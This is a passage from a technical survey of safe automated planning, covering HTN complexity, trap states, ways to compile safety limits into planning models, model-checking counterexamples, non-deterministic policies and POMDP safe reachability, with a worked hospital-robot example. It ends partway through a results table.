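In classical planning, an executable plan always exists because the empty plan is executable, but there may be none when the agent has to perform particular actions. Suppose the robot is in the hall with plenty of battery and must make exactly two moves, one from the hall to the lift and one from the hall to the corridor. Leaving the safety limits aside, it can make either move first, but then it is no longer in the hall and can't make the other, so neither order is executable. If it must also make a move from the lift back to the hall, it can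 go to the lift, return and then enter the corridor.

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning poses this kind of problem. The planner starts with a network of tasks and constraints on their order. Some tasks are actions, and others are compound tasks that the planner must replace with smaller networks until only actions remain. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of going to work, which consists of leaving the house, travelling and getting set up at the office. Leaving the house may mean taking the stairs or the elevator.

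They define four problems, each of which starts with a task network and a start state:

| Problem | Also given | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Plan Verification | a plan | Is the plan executable, and does some way of breaking down and ordering all the tasks produce it? |
| Plan Existence | nothing | Does some way of breaking down and ordering all the tasks produce an executable plan? |
| Action Executability | a list of actions, possibly with repeats | Can the agent execute a sequence that includes all of them? |
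| State Reachability | a set of facts | Can the agent execute a sequence that makes all of them true? |

In Action Executability and State Reachability, the agent may leave some tasks undone, but it must not perform a task before its required predecessors. So in the two-move example, "the robot is in the corridor" is reachable even though the robot can't complete both tasks. None of these problems includes safety limits, so State Reachability concerns whether the agent can reach a goal at all, not whether it can do so safely.

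Brand and colleagues first consider networks without compound tasks, where all four problems are in NP because the agent performs each task at most once, so a plan can't be longer than the list of tasks. Plan Existence and State Reachability are NP-complete even when the tasks form separate chains, there are at most five different actions, and the world has at most four states. Action Executability is at least as hard as Plan Existence, because one can check whether the agent can complete every task by adding a final task that must follow all the others and checking whether the agent can perform it.

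The difficulty of these problems comes from interleaving the chains rather than from the size of the world, since with only four states the backward algorithm would stop after at most four rounds. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether several words can be combined to form a given longer word if each keeps its letters in order. A planner has to keep track of which tasks it has already used, which multiplies the number of situations it must distinguish.

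All four problems take polynomial time if the tasks form a single chain. They also take polynomial time if the tasks have no ordering constraints and the number of states has a fixed bound, though Plan Verification doesn't need the bound. In the unordered case, State Reachability is simpler than Action Executability. Any path to a state still reaches it without its loops, so it is enough to check whether there are enough tasks to supply the actions on some path that visits no state twice. For Action Executability, the loops may contain required actions. Brand and colleagues therefore choose a main path and a set of loops, then use integer programming to find how many times to follow each loop.

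The polynomial-time results still hold for networks with compound tasks if there are fixed bounds on the initial number of compound tasks, the size of the networks that replace them and the depth of the hierarchy. If any one of these bounds is missing, Plan Existence, Action Executability and State Reachability become NP-hard, even when the order of the tasks is almost completely fixed.

Plan Verification can also be hard. It is NP-complete for separate chains of tasks, even with only two actions that have no preconditions or effects. Every sequence of these actions is executable, so the difficulty comes entirely from deciding whether the plan matches the tasks.

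### Planners that only test plans

Some planners propose complete plans and use a validator to accept or reject them. One safe plan is enough to prove that the goal is safely reachable. If a plan breaks a limit at its third step, the planner can discard every plan that begins with the same three steps, but the goal may still be safely reachable by a different plan.

From the dock with 4 units, the original robot without a wait action has 23 executable plans, counting the empty one. A planner could test them all and conclude that none is safe. With a wait action there are infinitely many, so the planner needs a maximum plan length. The shortest safe plan never visits a state twice, and 25 states are within the limits, so the planner can stop at 24 actions. In a task with 50 atoms, the maximum could be about 10¹⁵ actions. Testing plans is therefore a reasonable way to find a safe plan, but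 it usually takes too long to prove that none exists.

Trap states give a shorter proof. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies plans that must never make a given condition ϕ true. It defines a set of states as a ϕ-trap if every goal state in the set satisfies ϕ and every transition out of the set starts or ends in a state that satisfies ϕ. The agent then can't get from the set to the goal without making ϕ true at some point. The robot's 10 trap states form a ϕ-trap, where ϕ means "a limit is broken". None of them is at the ward, and every move from one of them either leads to another or breaks a limit. Readers can confirm this by checking the moves from each state, without considering complete plans.

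Steinmetz and colleagues built a planner that learns traps as it searches forwards. When the search reaches a group of states whose successors outside the group are all in a known trap, the planner adds the group to the trap. It describes the group as generally as it can, so that the trap also covers similar states it has not yet visited. They compared this planner with one that only discarded states satisfying ϕ. Of 290 tasks with no safe plan, the simpler planner proved 83 unsolvable within 30 minutes, and the trap learner, which started with some traps computed in advance, proved 139. Traps helped much less on 573 tasks that had a safe plan, raising the number solved from 271 to 279. In some of these domains, such as one about scheduling production and deliveries, the avoid condition creates no trap states, so looking for them only takes up time.

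## Writing safety limits into the planning model

Steinmetz and colleagues' planner handles avoid conditions during search, but most planners accept only actions, a start state and a goal. To get safe plans from one of these, a designer has to write the limits into the model by adding preconditions, keeping a running count of dangerous events, or stating constraints on the whole trace. All three methods allow the same plans for the hospital robot, but they differ in which kinds of limit they can express and in how much a validator can report about a rejected plan.

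### Extra preconditions

The designer of the hospital robot can delete every move that leads into the wet corridor and require the battery to hold at least 2 units before each remaining move, instead of 1. A move uses 1 unit, so the robot always arrives with at least 1 left.

Regression gives the general recipe. If S is the safety limit, the new precondition of action a is

pre′(a) = pre(a) ∧ R_a(S),

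so the agent can perform a only if S will hold afterwards. For a move into the corridor, R_a(S) is false, which removes the move. For any other move it is b ≥ 2.

If the start state is within the limits, a plan is executable in the new model exactly when it is executable in the old one and stays within the limits throughout. The valid plans of the new model are then the safe plans of the old one, and any planner can search for them. The start state must be within the limits because the new preconditions check only the states that actions lead to. If a robot started in the corridor, which is outside the limits, a plan to drive it out would still be executable in the new model.

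The drawback, as with Beagle 2's battery minimum, is that "not executable" can mean either impossible or merely forbidden. For the lift plan with 4 units, VAL's advice would be that the last move needs a battery of at least 2 and the battery is at 1. Staff might be willing to waive the hospital's rule in an emergency, but the advice doesn't show that the 2 comes from a rule. Zhang and colleagues distinguish impossible steps from forbidden ones by compiling each task into a basic problem without safety information and a second problem with it, then checking every plan against both.

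The new preconditions also don't keep the robot out of trap states, so a controller that checks only the next move can still leave it stuck on the landing. Preventing this requires stronger preconditions that keep the robot inside the winning set, and those preconditions change with the goal.

### When preconditions are not enough

The recipe is exact for limits on single states, in a model where each action has one outcome and nothing else changes the world.

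A limit that depends on past actions can't be written as a precondition on the original state. Starting from the dock with 5 units of battery, the robot can reach the hall with 2 units left after either a trip to the lift or a return to the dock. If it is allowed to use the lift only once, it can enter the lift in the second case but not in the first, even though its location and battery level are the same. The model needs an extra fact that records whether the robot has already used the lift.

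Events between actions cause a different problem, because a false precondition only stops the agent from taking an action and can't stop anything else from happening. If a cleaner mops the hall while the robot is standing there, the robot ends up on a wet floor without having moved.

When an action has outcomes that the agent does not choose, its preconditions must ensure that every possible outcome respects the limit. If a move sometimes uses 2 units, the designer has to require 3 beforehand, because a robot that starts with 2 may arrive with none.

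*Validating Generalized Plans in the Presence of Incomplete Information*, an early AAAI conference paper by Winslett, compares two ways for an agent to find out whether it can use a generalized plan for a goal without passing through any forbidden state. Winslett's example is "Can I get to the airport in time without speeding?" The agent could add the new constraints to the preconditions of all its operators. Or it could leave the operators alone and try to prove that the constraints hold in every world that might arise during the plan, from any start state consistent with what it knows.

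Winslett found the two approaches very similar in computational complexity, so complexity gives little reason to prefer either. The proof has the advantage of leaving the original preconditions intact, so Robbie can still distinguish impossible steps from forbidden ones.

### A danger counter

Zhang and colleagues let dangerous actions go ahead and count them. Their model has an extra whole-number variable d, the danger counter. The modeller marks some actions as danger actions and gives each such action a a condition c_a and an increment δ_a. If aᵢ is the i-th action of the plan and sᵢ₋₁ the state before it, then

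dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δ_a if aᵢ is a danger action a and its condition c_a holds in sᵢ₋₁,

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A plan of n actions is safe if it is valid and its final danger dₙ is at most d_max, the most the designer will tolerate. This bound becomes part of the goal, so a planner that handles numbers can search for safe plans in the usual way. In DESPITE, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built to test plans written by language models, d starts at 0 and d_max is 0, so a single dangerous action makes a plan unsafe.

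For the hospital robot, the designer can add 1 to d for every move into the corridor and for every move made with exactly 1 unit of battery, since that move leaves the battery empty. The lift plan with 4 units then runs to the end and finishes with d = 1. The validator can report that the robot can carry out the plan but that the plan breaks a limit. A single counter doesn't show which limit was broken, but the designer could give each limit its own counter.

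Zhang and colleagues also allow negative increments, for actions such as cleaning up a spill or securing a loose object, which changes what the bound means. Suppose the robot can dry its wheels at the ward, which subtracts 1 from d. It can then drive through the wet corridor, dry its wheels and finish with d = 0. The plan counts as safe even though the robot entered a place it must never enter. If drying has no condition attached, the robot could even dry its wheels first, bringing d to −1, so that a later trip through the corridor only brings d back to 0.

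This is reasonable for some harms. A spill that the robot has mopped up may no longer matter, and Weld and Etzioni's *restore* constraints likewise apply only at the end of a plan. If a limit must hold throughout the plan, the designer should allow no negative increments. The counter then never falls, so if its final value is within the bound, every earlier value was too. A bound above 0 still permits some danger, and Zhang and colleagues intend it for cases where a few minor dangers are acceptable.

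Only actions increase the counter d, so it may not reflect the danger of staying in one place. A robot can wait in the corridor for an hour without increasing d unless the modeller also marks waiting there as dangerous.

### Constraints on the whole trace

PDDL3 lets the designer state limits on the trace directly. Gerevini and Long define operators such as *always*, *sometime* and *at-most-once*, as well as operators for deadlines and time windows. Action preconditions cannot use these operators and still refer only to the situation in which the agent acts.

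For the hospital robot, the two original limits become "always outside the wet corridor" and "always at least 1 unit of battery", and the lift rule becomes "at most once in the lift". *At-most-once* counts unbroken stretches of states, so a robot that waits in the lift for three steps has used it only once. If it leaves and returns, that counts as a second use.

The designer must state these as hard constraints. PDDL3 also has preferences, which a plan may violate, and the plan's overall score can add a penalty for violations to other terms such as fuel use. If "always outside the corridor" were a preference with a penalty of 10, a planner minimising the total would take the corridor whenever that reduced the other terms by more than 10.

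Many planners do not support trajectory constraints, so researchers have written compilers that translate them into ordinary preconditions, effects and goals. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) presents one called TCORE. It adds monitoring atoms, extra facts that record the relevant history. "Seen φ" means φ has held at some point, and "satisfied" means a constraint is currently met. The table shows what TCORE adds for five kinds of constraint.

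| Constraint | Meaning | Added to each action a | Added to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ holds in every state | precondition R_a(φ) | – |
| at-most-once φ | φ holds during at most one unbroken stretch | precondition ¬(seen φ ∧ ¬φ ∧ R_a(φ)); if R_a(φ), record "seen φ" | – |
| sometime-before φ ψ | φ holds only if ψ held in an earlier state | precondition R_a(φ) → seen ψ; if R_a(ψ), record "seen ψ" | – |
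| sometime φ | φ holds in some state | if R_a(φ), record "satisfied" | satisfied |
| sometime-after φ ψ | whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or later | if R_a(ψ), record "satisfied"; if R_a(φ) ∧ ¬R_a(ψ), erase it | satisfied |

The top row uses the extra-precondition method again, so *always* needs no new atoms. For the lift rule, φ is "the robot is in the lift". The robot's first visit to the lift makes "seen φ" true. If the robot goes back to the hall and tries to re-enter the lift, "seen φ" is true, φ is false and the move would make φ true, so the new precondition blocks it. Tracking "seen φ" adds one bit to the state, which at most doubles the number of states.

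Bonassi and colleagues divide the constraints into two classes. Once a plan breaks *always*, *at-most-once* or *sometime-before*, no later action can repair it, so the planner can discard every plan with that beginning. A plan that has not yet met *sometime* or *sometime-after* may still do so, so those constraints add conditions to the goal instead of the preconditions. Bonassi and colleagues prove that the compiled problem has a solution if and only if the original has one. On 416 test problems, planning with TCORE solved 311, while the next best of five other methods solved 235.

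TCORE needs a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects it can apply to. In one domain with many combinations, it often failed to finish making the copies. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, avoid this with two compilers that keep variables in the actions. On their test problems, TCORE produced about 21,000 actions on average, and the new compilers produced 7 or 8. The number of problems solved hardly changed. Of 280 problems, the planner solved 246 and 238 with the two new compilers, and 245 with TCORE. This planner makes copies of the actions anyway. TCORE did best on a separate set of problems with hundreds of constraints.

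### Blocking a step or blocking the next one

One of the compilers by Mantenoglou and colleagues works like TCORE and blocks any step that would break a limit. The other, LCC, handles "always φ" without regression, by adding φ itself as a precondition of every action. The agent can therefore enter a state where φ is false, but it cannot act from there. These preconditions alone would not catch a limit broken in the final state, so LCC also requires every plan to end with an added action, *fin*, which has the same preconditions.

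Here is how the robot's plans fare under each method:

| Plan | Original model | Extra preconditions | Danger counter | LCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock straight to ward | stops at move 1 | stops at move 1 | stops at move 1 | stops at move 1 |
| Corridor route, 4 units | reaches ward | stops at move 2 | reaches ward, d = 1 | stops at move 3 |
| Lift route, 3 units | stops at move 4 | stops at move 3 | stops at move 4, d = 1 | stops at move 4 |
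| Lift route, 4 units | reaches ward | stops at move 4 | reaches ward, d = 1 | reaches ward, stops at *fin* |
| Lift route, 5 units | reaches ward | accepted | accepted, d = 0 | accepted |

All three methods accept only the bottom plan, but they differ on which steps of the other plans are executable. Where a validator stops therefore depends partly on how the designer wrote the limits. This matters if a controller uses the same model while the robot is moving. With LCC's preconditions, the controller would allow the robot to drive into the wet corridor and then prevent it from leaving. LCC is correct for complete plans that end with *fin*, and Mantenoglou and colleagues claim no more than that.

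### Searching a model for unsafe plans

A designer who has left a limit out of the model can check whether the omission matters by using a model checker to search for a sequence of actions that breaks the limit. In *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties*, Anas Shrinah and Kerstin Eder argue that this can raise false alarms. The checker may return an executable sequence that breaks the limit but never reaches the goal, and no sound planner (one whose plans are always valid) would return that sequence as a plan.

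The paper cites such a case from earlier work on a mission planner. The planner had to schedule five activities that produced data, using a buffer that held four blocks and two activities that freed space in it. The checker found a schedule that ran both space-freeing activities at the start, when the buffer was empty. The buffer then filled up, and the fifth data-producing activity could not run. But the planner's goal was to run all five, so it would have rejected this schedule anyway.

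Shrinah and Eder worry that designers will respond to false alarms by restricting the model in ways that block behaviour the system needs. They therefore define a valid planning counterexample as a non-redundant plan (one with no steps that could be left out) that achieves the goal g but violates the safety property p.

To search for one, they change the model M into M′ by adding "the goal does not hold yet" as a condition on every transition, so that nothing can happen once the agent reaches the goal. They then ask the checker to test the property

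p′ = ¬(F ¬p ∧ F g),

where F means "at some point". A run that violates p′ breaks p at some point and reaches g at some point. Since M′ stops at the goal, the breach can't come afterwards. If no run violates p′, every run that reaches the goal satisfies p all the way. Stopping at the goal loses no plan that ends on first reaching it, so the result carries over to those plans in M. Shrinah and Eder conclude that the method returns a valid planning counterexample if and only if one exists.

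One half of that proof has a gap because M′ rules out detours after the goal but not before it. The checker could return the earlier plan in which the robot visits the corridor on its way to the lift, even though that plan is redundant. Someone therefore has to test each counterexample for redundancy before treating it as valid. The other half of the result still holds. If the checker finds no counterexample, every plan that stops on first reaching the goal is safe, including plans with detours.

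A planner can do the same search. The designer adds the opposite of the safety limit as a trajectory constraint, such as "sometime in the corridor", and asks for a plan. If a planner that searches exhaustively finds none, every plan for that goal respects the limit.

### The cave divers

Shrinah and Eder tried both tools on a cave-diving problem from the 2014 planning competition. A diver carries up to four oxygen tanks and uses one for each swim between locations and one for each photo. The diver can surface only at the entrance. The safety property is that the diver never drowns, which means never being underwater away from the entrance without a full tank in hand or at the same location. The goal is to photograph the first location beyond the entrance and return to the surface.

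| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Any sequence that breaks the property | The diver enters with one tank, swims to the first location and drowns |
| Property and goal, but without the return to the surface | The diver enters with two tanks, takes the photo and drowns |
| Property and full goal, in the original model M | The diver takes the photo, surfaces, goes back in with the last tank and drowns |
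| Property and full goal, in M′ | No counterexample |

The bottom search found nothing because a diver without oxygen can neither swim nor surface. No plan that ends at the surface can include drowning, so the goal acts as a safety limit. In the second search, where the goal leaves out the return, the drowning plan is valid and a sound planner could return it. Shrinah and Eder call such plans illegal because they ignore the safety part of the goal. But the model allows a user to ask for only the photo, so a verdict of "safe" applies only to the model combined with a particular goal.

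Adding the goal can make the search longer or shorter. Shrinah and Eder measured this on artificial models with about a million states. When the error was closer to the start than the goal was, their method examined more states than an ordinary search, which could stop as soon as it found the error. When the model had no error, the model checker examined fewer states than an ordinary search because it didn't need to search beyond the goal, but the planner examined more once the goal was over three steps away because the added constraint made its model more complicated.

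A result of "no counterexample" covers one start state and one goal, and it assumes a sound planner that produces a complete plan. A language model asked for a plan doesn't guarantee this, and neither does a system that starts acting before its plan is complete. Such a system might send the diver in with one tank, as in the top row of the table.

Interrupting a verified plan is less dangerous in itself, because every state along the plan respects the limits. The next plan can still cause problems, because it has a new start state and perhaps a new goal. Suppose the hospital robot sets out along the lift route with 5 units of charge, and staff stop it on the landing with 2 left. If they call it back to the hall, the only valid plan takes it through the lift and leaves it in the hall with an empty battery.

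## Uncertain outcomes and hidden states

The plans so far had a single trace, because each action had one outcome in a given state. If an action can have several outcomes, δ(s, a) is a set of states and a plan can have many traces. Executability and safe reachability then each have two versions, one requiring that some run succeeds and the other that every run does.

### Executable and strongly executable

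In an example from Li and Wang's *Achieving while maintaining* (2016), an agent in state s₁ plans to do a and then b. Action a may lead to s₂ or s₃. In s₂ the agent can do b, which leads to a state where q is true, but in s₃ it cannot do b. The plan ab is executable in s₁ because one run completes it, but it is not strongly executable because another run stops in s₃ before b.

A plan a₁…aₙ is strongly executable in s if, for every k from 0 to n − 1, the agent can perform aₖ₊₁ in every state that the first k actions might lead to. If each action has only one outcome, "executable" and "strongly executable" mean the same thing.

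The recursive test from the situation calculus splits accordingly. As in dynamic logic, ⟨a⟩ stands for some outcome of a and [a] for every outcome. Both tests are true for the empty plan, and for longer plans

Exec(a·δ) = ⟨a⟩Exec(δ),

StrongExec(a·δ) = Poss(a) ∧ [a]StrongExec(δ).

When actions can have several outcomes, ⟨δ⟩φ alone is no longer enough to show that the plan δ will achieve φ. In Li and Wang's example, ⟨ab⟩q is true because one run ends in a state where q holds. The formula [ab]q is also true, because it covers only completed runs and the run that stops in s₃ never completes ab. Both formulas are therefore true even though the plan can get stuck.

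A checker can still run the plan forwards, but it has to track the set of states the agent might be in. At each step it tests the preconditions and limits in every state in the set, then collects all the outcomes into the next set. Traces that reach the same state at the same step merge, so the checker often handles far fewer states than there are traces.

### Knowing how to reach a goal within limits

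Li and Wang use strong executability to define a kind of knowledge. Their formula Khm(ψ, χ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ from ψ while maintaining χ in between, as when someone knows how to get rich without breaking the law. It is true if there is a single plan σ such that, from every state where ψ holds,

- σ is strongly executable;
- χ holds in every state σ might pass through, not counting the start and the end;
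- φ holds in every state where σ might end.

Because one plan must work from all the ψ-states, the agent doesn't need to know which one it is in. For the original hospital robot, let χ be the two safety limits and φ be "at the ward with at least 1 unit". The formula is true if ψ is "at the dock with at least 5 units", because the lift plan works from all those states, but false if ψ is "at the dock with at least 4 units".

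Leaving out the start and the end makes a difference when an agent joins two plans. Li and Wang's composition axiom is

Khm(p, o, r) ∧ Khm(r, o, q) ∧ U(r → o) → Khm(p, o, q),

where U(r → o) means that o holds in every state of the model where r holds. The state in which the agent switches plans is the end of one plan and the start of the other, so neither Khm formula on the left tests it against o. In the joined plan it is an intermediate state, and it has to satisfy o like any other.

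Let o be "outside the wet corridor", ignoring the battery. The robot can go from the hall to the corridor in one move, and from the corridor to the ward in another. A one-move plan has no intermediate states, so both plans satisfy their Khm formulas. Joined, they take the robot from the hall to the ward through the corridor. The axiom does not apply to the joined plan, because U(r → o) would require every state in the corridor to be outside the corridor.

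The rest of the proof depends on strong executability. Every state in which the p-to-r plan might end satisfies r, and the r-to-q plan works from every r-state, so the joined plan can't get stuck where the second plan begins. Wang's earlier logic of knowing how put no limits on intermediate states and needed no extra condition for joining plans.

A safe plan must also respect the limits o at its start and end, which Li and Wang's language expresses as Khm(p ∧ o, o, r ∧ o). When two such plans are chained, the state where they join therefore satisfies o. A hospital can verify each leg of a delivery separately and then chain the legs, provided each check covers the endpoints and each leg guarantees everything the next one relies on, such as enough charge.

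### Optimistic and secure plans

*A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* makes the same distinction for plans with a goal. A plan is optimistic if at least one course of events leads from a permitted start state to the goal. It is secure if, from every permitted start state and whatever happens, the next action is always executable and the goal holds at the end. As with the "safe" plans of Kakas and colleagues, this definition excludes harm only if the designer writes limits on harm into the problem.

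The paper's planning language has a statement, "forbidden", that discards any state in which a given condition holds. Suppose a move towards the lift sometimes makes the robot skid into the wet corridor. If the designer uses this statement to forbid the corridor, the skid disappears from the model and only the successful outcome remains. The plan then counts as secure, although the real robot may still skid. The statement is suitable for ruling out impossible states, such as a robot being in two places at once. A limit that an unlucky outcome could break belongs in the preconditions or in a danger counter.

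Secure plans are also harder to find. Deciding whether an optimistic plan exists is NP-complete for plans of a fixed length and PSPACE-complete for plans of any length, as in STRIPS. For secure plans, the same two problems are Σ₃ᴾ-complete and NEXPTIME-complete. Σ₃ᴾ contains problems of the form "is there an x such that for every y there is a z?" Here x is the plan, y is a course of events, and z is a legal state that the plan's next action can lead to. For problems in NEXPTIME, the proof of a "yes" answer can be exponentially long.

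### Policies that respond to outcomes

A secure plan fixes its actions in advance, so the agent can't adjust them based on what it sees along the way. If the agent can observe the state after each action, it can follow a policy instead. Researchers call this setting fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning. A policy is a weak solution if some run reaches the goal and a strong solution if every run does.

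Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, set out the standard computation of the states that have each kind of solution. Both versions start from the goal states and work backwards, as the deterministic algorithm did. In each round,

- the weak version adds a state if some applicable action has *at least one* outcome in the set;
- the strong version adds a state if some applicable action has *all* its outcomes in the set.

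To include the safety limits, the algorithm again starts from S_G ∩ L and adds only states in L. The weak version then finds the states from which some run reaches a goal safely, and the strong version finds the states from which a policy can guarantee reaching a goal safely.

The strong cyclic solution lies between these. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) defines it as a policy that can still reach the goal from any state it leads to, though a run may loop along the way. *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) explains that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if the outcomes are fair, meaning that an action repeated endlessly in the same state has each of its outcomes infinitely often. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes strong solutions as winning strategies against an adversary and strong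 cyclic ones as winning strategies against nature.

| What the agent can count on | Fixed plan | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Some run reaches the goal | optimistic | weak |
| Every run reaches the goal, if outcomes are fair | – | strong cyclic |
| Every run reaches the goal | secure | strong |

Finding a strong policy is EXPTIME-complete, so planners look for compact ways to store the sets. If preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, making another fact true never hurts, so Aminof and colleagues' planner stores only the smallest sets of facts from which the agent can win. As in regression with sets of atoms, a negative condition such as "not in the corridor" needs an extra atom. The planner solved at least as many problems as the leading competing planners in every domain tested. It was slower on small and medium-sized problems but faster on large ones.

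### An unreliable lift

Suppose each attempt by the hospital robot to enter the lift fails independently with probability 0.1. A failed attempt uses 1 unit of battery and leaves the robot in the hall. The battery can now hold more than 5 units, and the two limits are unchanged.

The fixed lift plan "hall, lift, landing, ward" now behaves like ab. If the robot fails to enter the lift, its next move is to the landing, which it can't reach from the hall. With at least 5 units, the robot completes the plan and arrives safely with probability 0.9. The plan is executable but not strongly executable, and optimistic but not secure. A bigger battery doesn't help, and neither does adding a second "lift" to the plan, because a robot already in the lift can't enter it again.

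A policy can limit retries to when they are needed. The robot needs 4 units in the hall to arrive safely, so it tries the lift while it has at least 4 and otherwise stops.

| Battery at the dock | Attempts it can afford | Probability of safe arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.999 |
| b ≥ 5 | b − 4 | 1 − 0.1^(b−4) |

The weak version of the backward algorithm finds the same battery thresholds as before, including 5 units at the dock. The strong version includes the lift with at least 3 units, the landing with at least 2 and the ward with at least 1. It includes no state in the hall or at the dock, because no finite battery guarantees reaching the goal from either place.

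This policy guarantees that the robot never breaks a limit, since it stops in the hall when it runs short, but it doesn't guarantee the delivery. Another policy could guarantee the delivery but not safety. From the dock with 5 units, the robot tries the lift once and, if that fails, takes the corridor with its remaining 3 units. It always reaches the ward, but in one run out of ten it gets there through the corridor. Without the limits, the corridor route is a strong solution from 3 units.

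There is no strong cyclic solution either, because each failure drains the battery and a robot in the hall with 3 units can no longer arrive safely. If failed attempts used no battery, the retry policy would be strong cyclic from 5 units. The chance of n failures in a row is 0.1ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the robot would arrive with probability 1. That conclusion depends on fairness, because if the lift is out of order, every attempt fails and the robot keeps trying forever.

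When no strong solution exists, Aminof and colleagues suggest a best-effort policy: no other policy does better in some environments and at least as well in all the rest. It can follow a strong policy from any state that has one, a weak policy from any other state that has one, and take any action elsewhere. For the robot at the dock with 5 units, this means trying the lift. But if the goal is "reach the ward within the limits", there is not even a weak solution from the hall with 3 units, so a best-effort policy may do anything there, including drive into the corridor. A designer who wants the robot to stop there has to specify that separately.

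A designer can bound the number of failures instead of assigning them probabilities. In *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues call a plan K-resilient if the agent can still reach the goal, replanning if needed, as long as at most K actions fail. In their model, a failed action changes nothing, and the agent may never try it again. A state is k-resilient if it already satisfies the goal, or if the agent has an action that leads to another k-resilient state and could handle k − 1 further failures without that action. The ban on retrying suits a blocked road better than a lift that works intermittently. The hospital robot has no 1-resilient safe plan because the lift is its only permitted route. If the robot may retry, using 1 unit each time, then 5 + K units guarantee safe arrival as long as the lift fails at most K times.

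### Thresholds on what the agent believes

The retry policy works because the robot can tell whether it has entered the lift. When an agent can't see its state directly, researchers usually model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Actions have outcomes with known probabilities, and after each action the agent gets an observation that gives some information about the hidden state. The agent keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the states. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

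b′(s′) = α · Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that a leads from s to s′, Z(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o on arrival, and α scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, define safe reachability over beliefs instead of states. They use two thresholds:

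- a belief is a goal belief if the probability of being in a goal state is above 1 − δ₁;
- a belief is safe if the probability of being in an unsafe state is below δ₂.

A policy is valid if, whatever the agent observes, it reaches a goal belief after passing only through safe ones.

In one example, a kitchen robot has to pick up a cup with its left or right hand. It must succeed with probability above 0.8 and keep the probability of a collision below 0.2. The left hand succeeds with probability 0.9 and the right with probability 0.85, and either hand collides with probability 0.1. A planner that maximises expected reward chooses the left hand, whatever the reward for success and the penalty for a collision. A planner that maximises reward subject to a limit of 0.2 on the expected cost of collisions also chooses the left hand.

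But after the robot uses its left hand, its imperfect sensor may detect no cup. The robot's belief then becomes 0.28 for a collision and 0.72 for holding the cup, which doesn't meet either threshold. Only using the right hand meets both thresholds after either observation. A limit on expected cost applies to the average over all possible observations, while safe reachability applies to each one. If the collision probability is below 0.2 after every possible observation, its average is also below 0.2, but the average can be below 0.2 even if the probability is higher after some observations.

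Wang and colleagues regard this as a better guarantee for work such as disaster rescue, where a mistake can do irreversible damage. Oddly, though, the sensor makes using the left hand invalid without making it any more dangerous, and the right hand is no less likely to collide. Without the sensor, the robot's belief after using the left hand would stay at 0.1 and 0.9, and the action would pass. The stricter test is most useful if the robot has to decide what to do next based on its belief.

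The safety threshold also applies to each belief separately, so small risks can add up to more than the threshold unless the model records past collisions. For example, a robot that passes five places, with an independent collision risk of 0.15 at each, could keep the risk in every belief below a threshold of 0.2, but its chance of at least one collision would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 0.56.

Whether a policy can reach a goal with more than a given probability is undecidable for POMDPs in general, so Wang and colleagues limit the number of steps. Their algorithm uses a constraint solver to find a plan that works for one series of observations. It then works backward through the plan, searching for a way to continue after each of the other observations. If it finds none, it rules out all plans with that beginning and searches for another. In a kitchen of 24 cells with a limit of 20 steps, there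 were at least 10²¹ possible plans, and the algorithm checked about 120 of them on the largest test. The running time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles.

### Winning regions

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) sets the thresholds at their extremes, so the probability of entering a bad state must be 0 and the probability of reaching a goal state must be 1. Then only the belief's support, the set of states with a probability above zero, matters.

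Suppose two doors lead out of the hall, one to the lift and one to the wet corridor, and the robot has no way to find out which is which. It has plenty of battery, and the lift is reliable again. If it knew which door led to the lift, it could deliver safely. Without that knowledge, neither door is acceptable, even if the robot is 99% sure that the left one leads to the lift. At that confidence, however, it could go left under the objective of Wang and colleagues with δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.05.

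A support is winning if some policy meets both requirements when starting from it, and a winning region is a set of winning supports. Any smaller support contained in a winning one is also winning, since the agent has fewer possibilities to handle. But combining two winning supports does not always produce a winning one, as in the door example.

The agent may also need memory. In an example maze from Junges and colleagues, three corridor cells look identical. The goal is south of the middle one, and bad states are south of the other two. An agent that starts in one of the outer cells has to go north, go round to the middle cell and then go south, so it must act differently in cells that look the same. A policy that tracks the agent's current support can do this.

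Junges and colleagues define two properties of a set of supports. The set is deadlock-free if the agent always has an action that is certain to keep it in the set. It is productive if every support in it also has a path to the goal along which no action risks leaving the set. This is the earlier distinction between staying safe forever and arriving safely. They use productive sets to build shields, which block any action that might take the agent out of the set. A shielded agent never enters a bad state, but it might never reach the goal. They prove that it reaches the goal with probability 1 if it is fair, meaning that it keeps trying every permitted action in any support it keeps returning to. An agent that chooses randomly among the permitted actions is fair.

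The probabilities of the transitions don't affect the region, so a designer needs to know only which transitions are possible. This is a considerable advantage over threshold methods, which need the probabilities. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also relies on the fact that the region doesn't depend on the probabilities.

The number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states, and deciding whether a support is winning is EXPTIME-complete. Junges and colleagues therefore avoid building the whole set. Their algorithm gradually expands a region of winning supports. It uses a solver to find a simple policy that wins from some support outside the region, adds the winning supports it finds, and from then on counts entering the region as reaching the goal. It repeats this until the solver finds nothing new. Every region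 it produces contains only winning supports, but it may miss some.

They tested it on 12 problems with a limit of 15 minutes each:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
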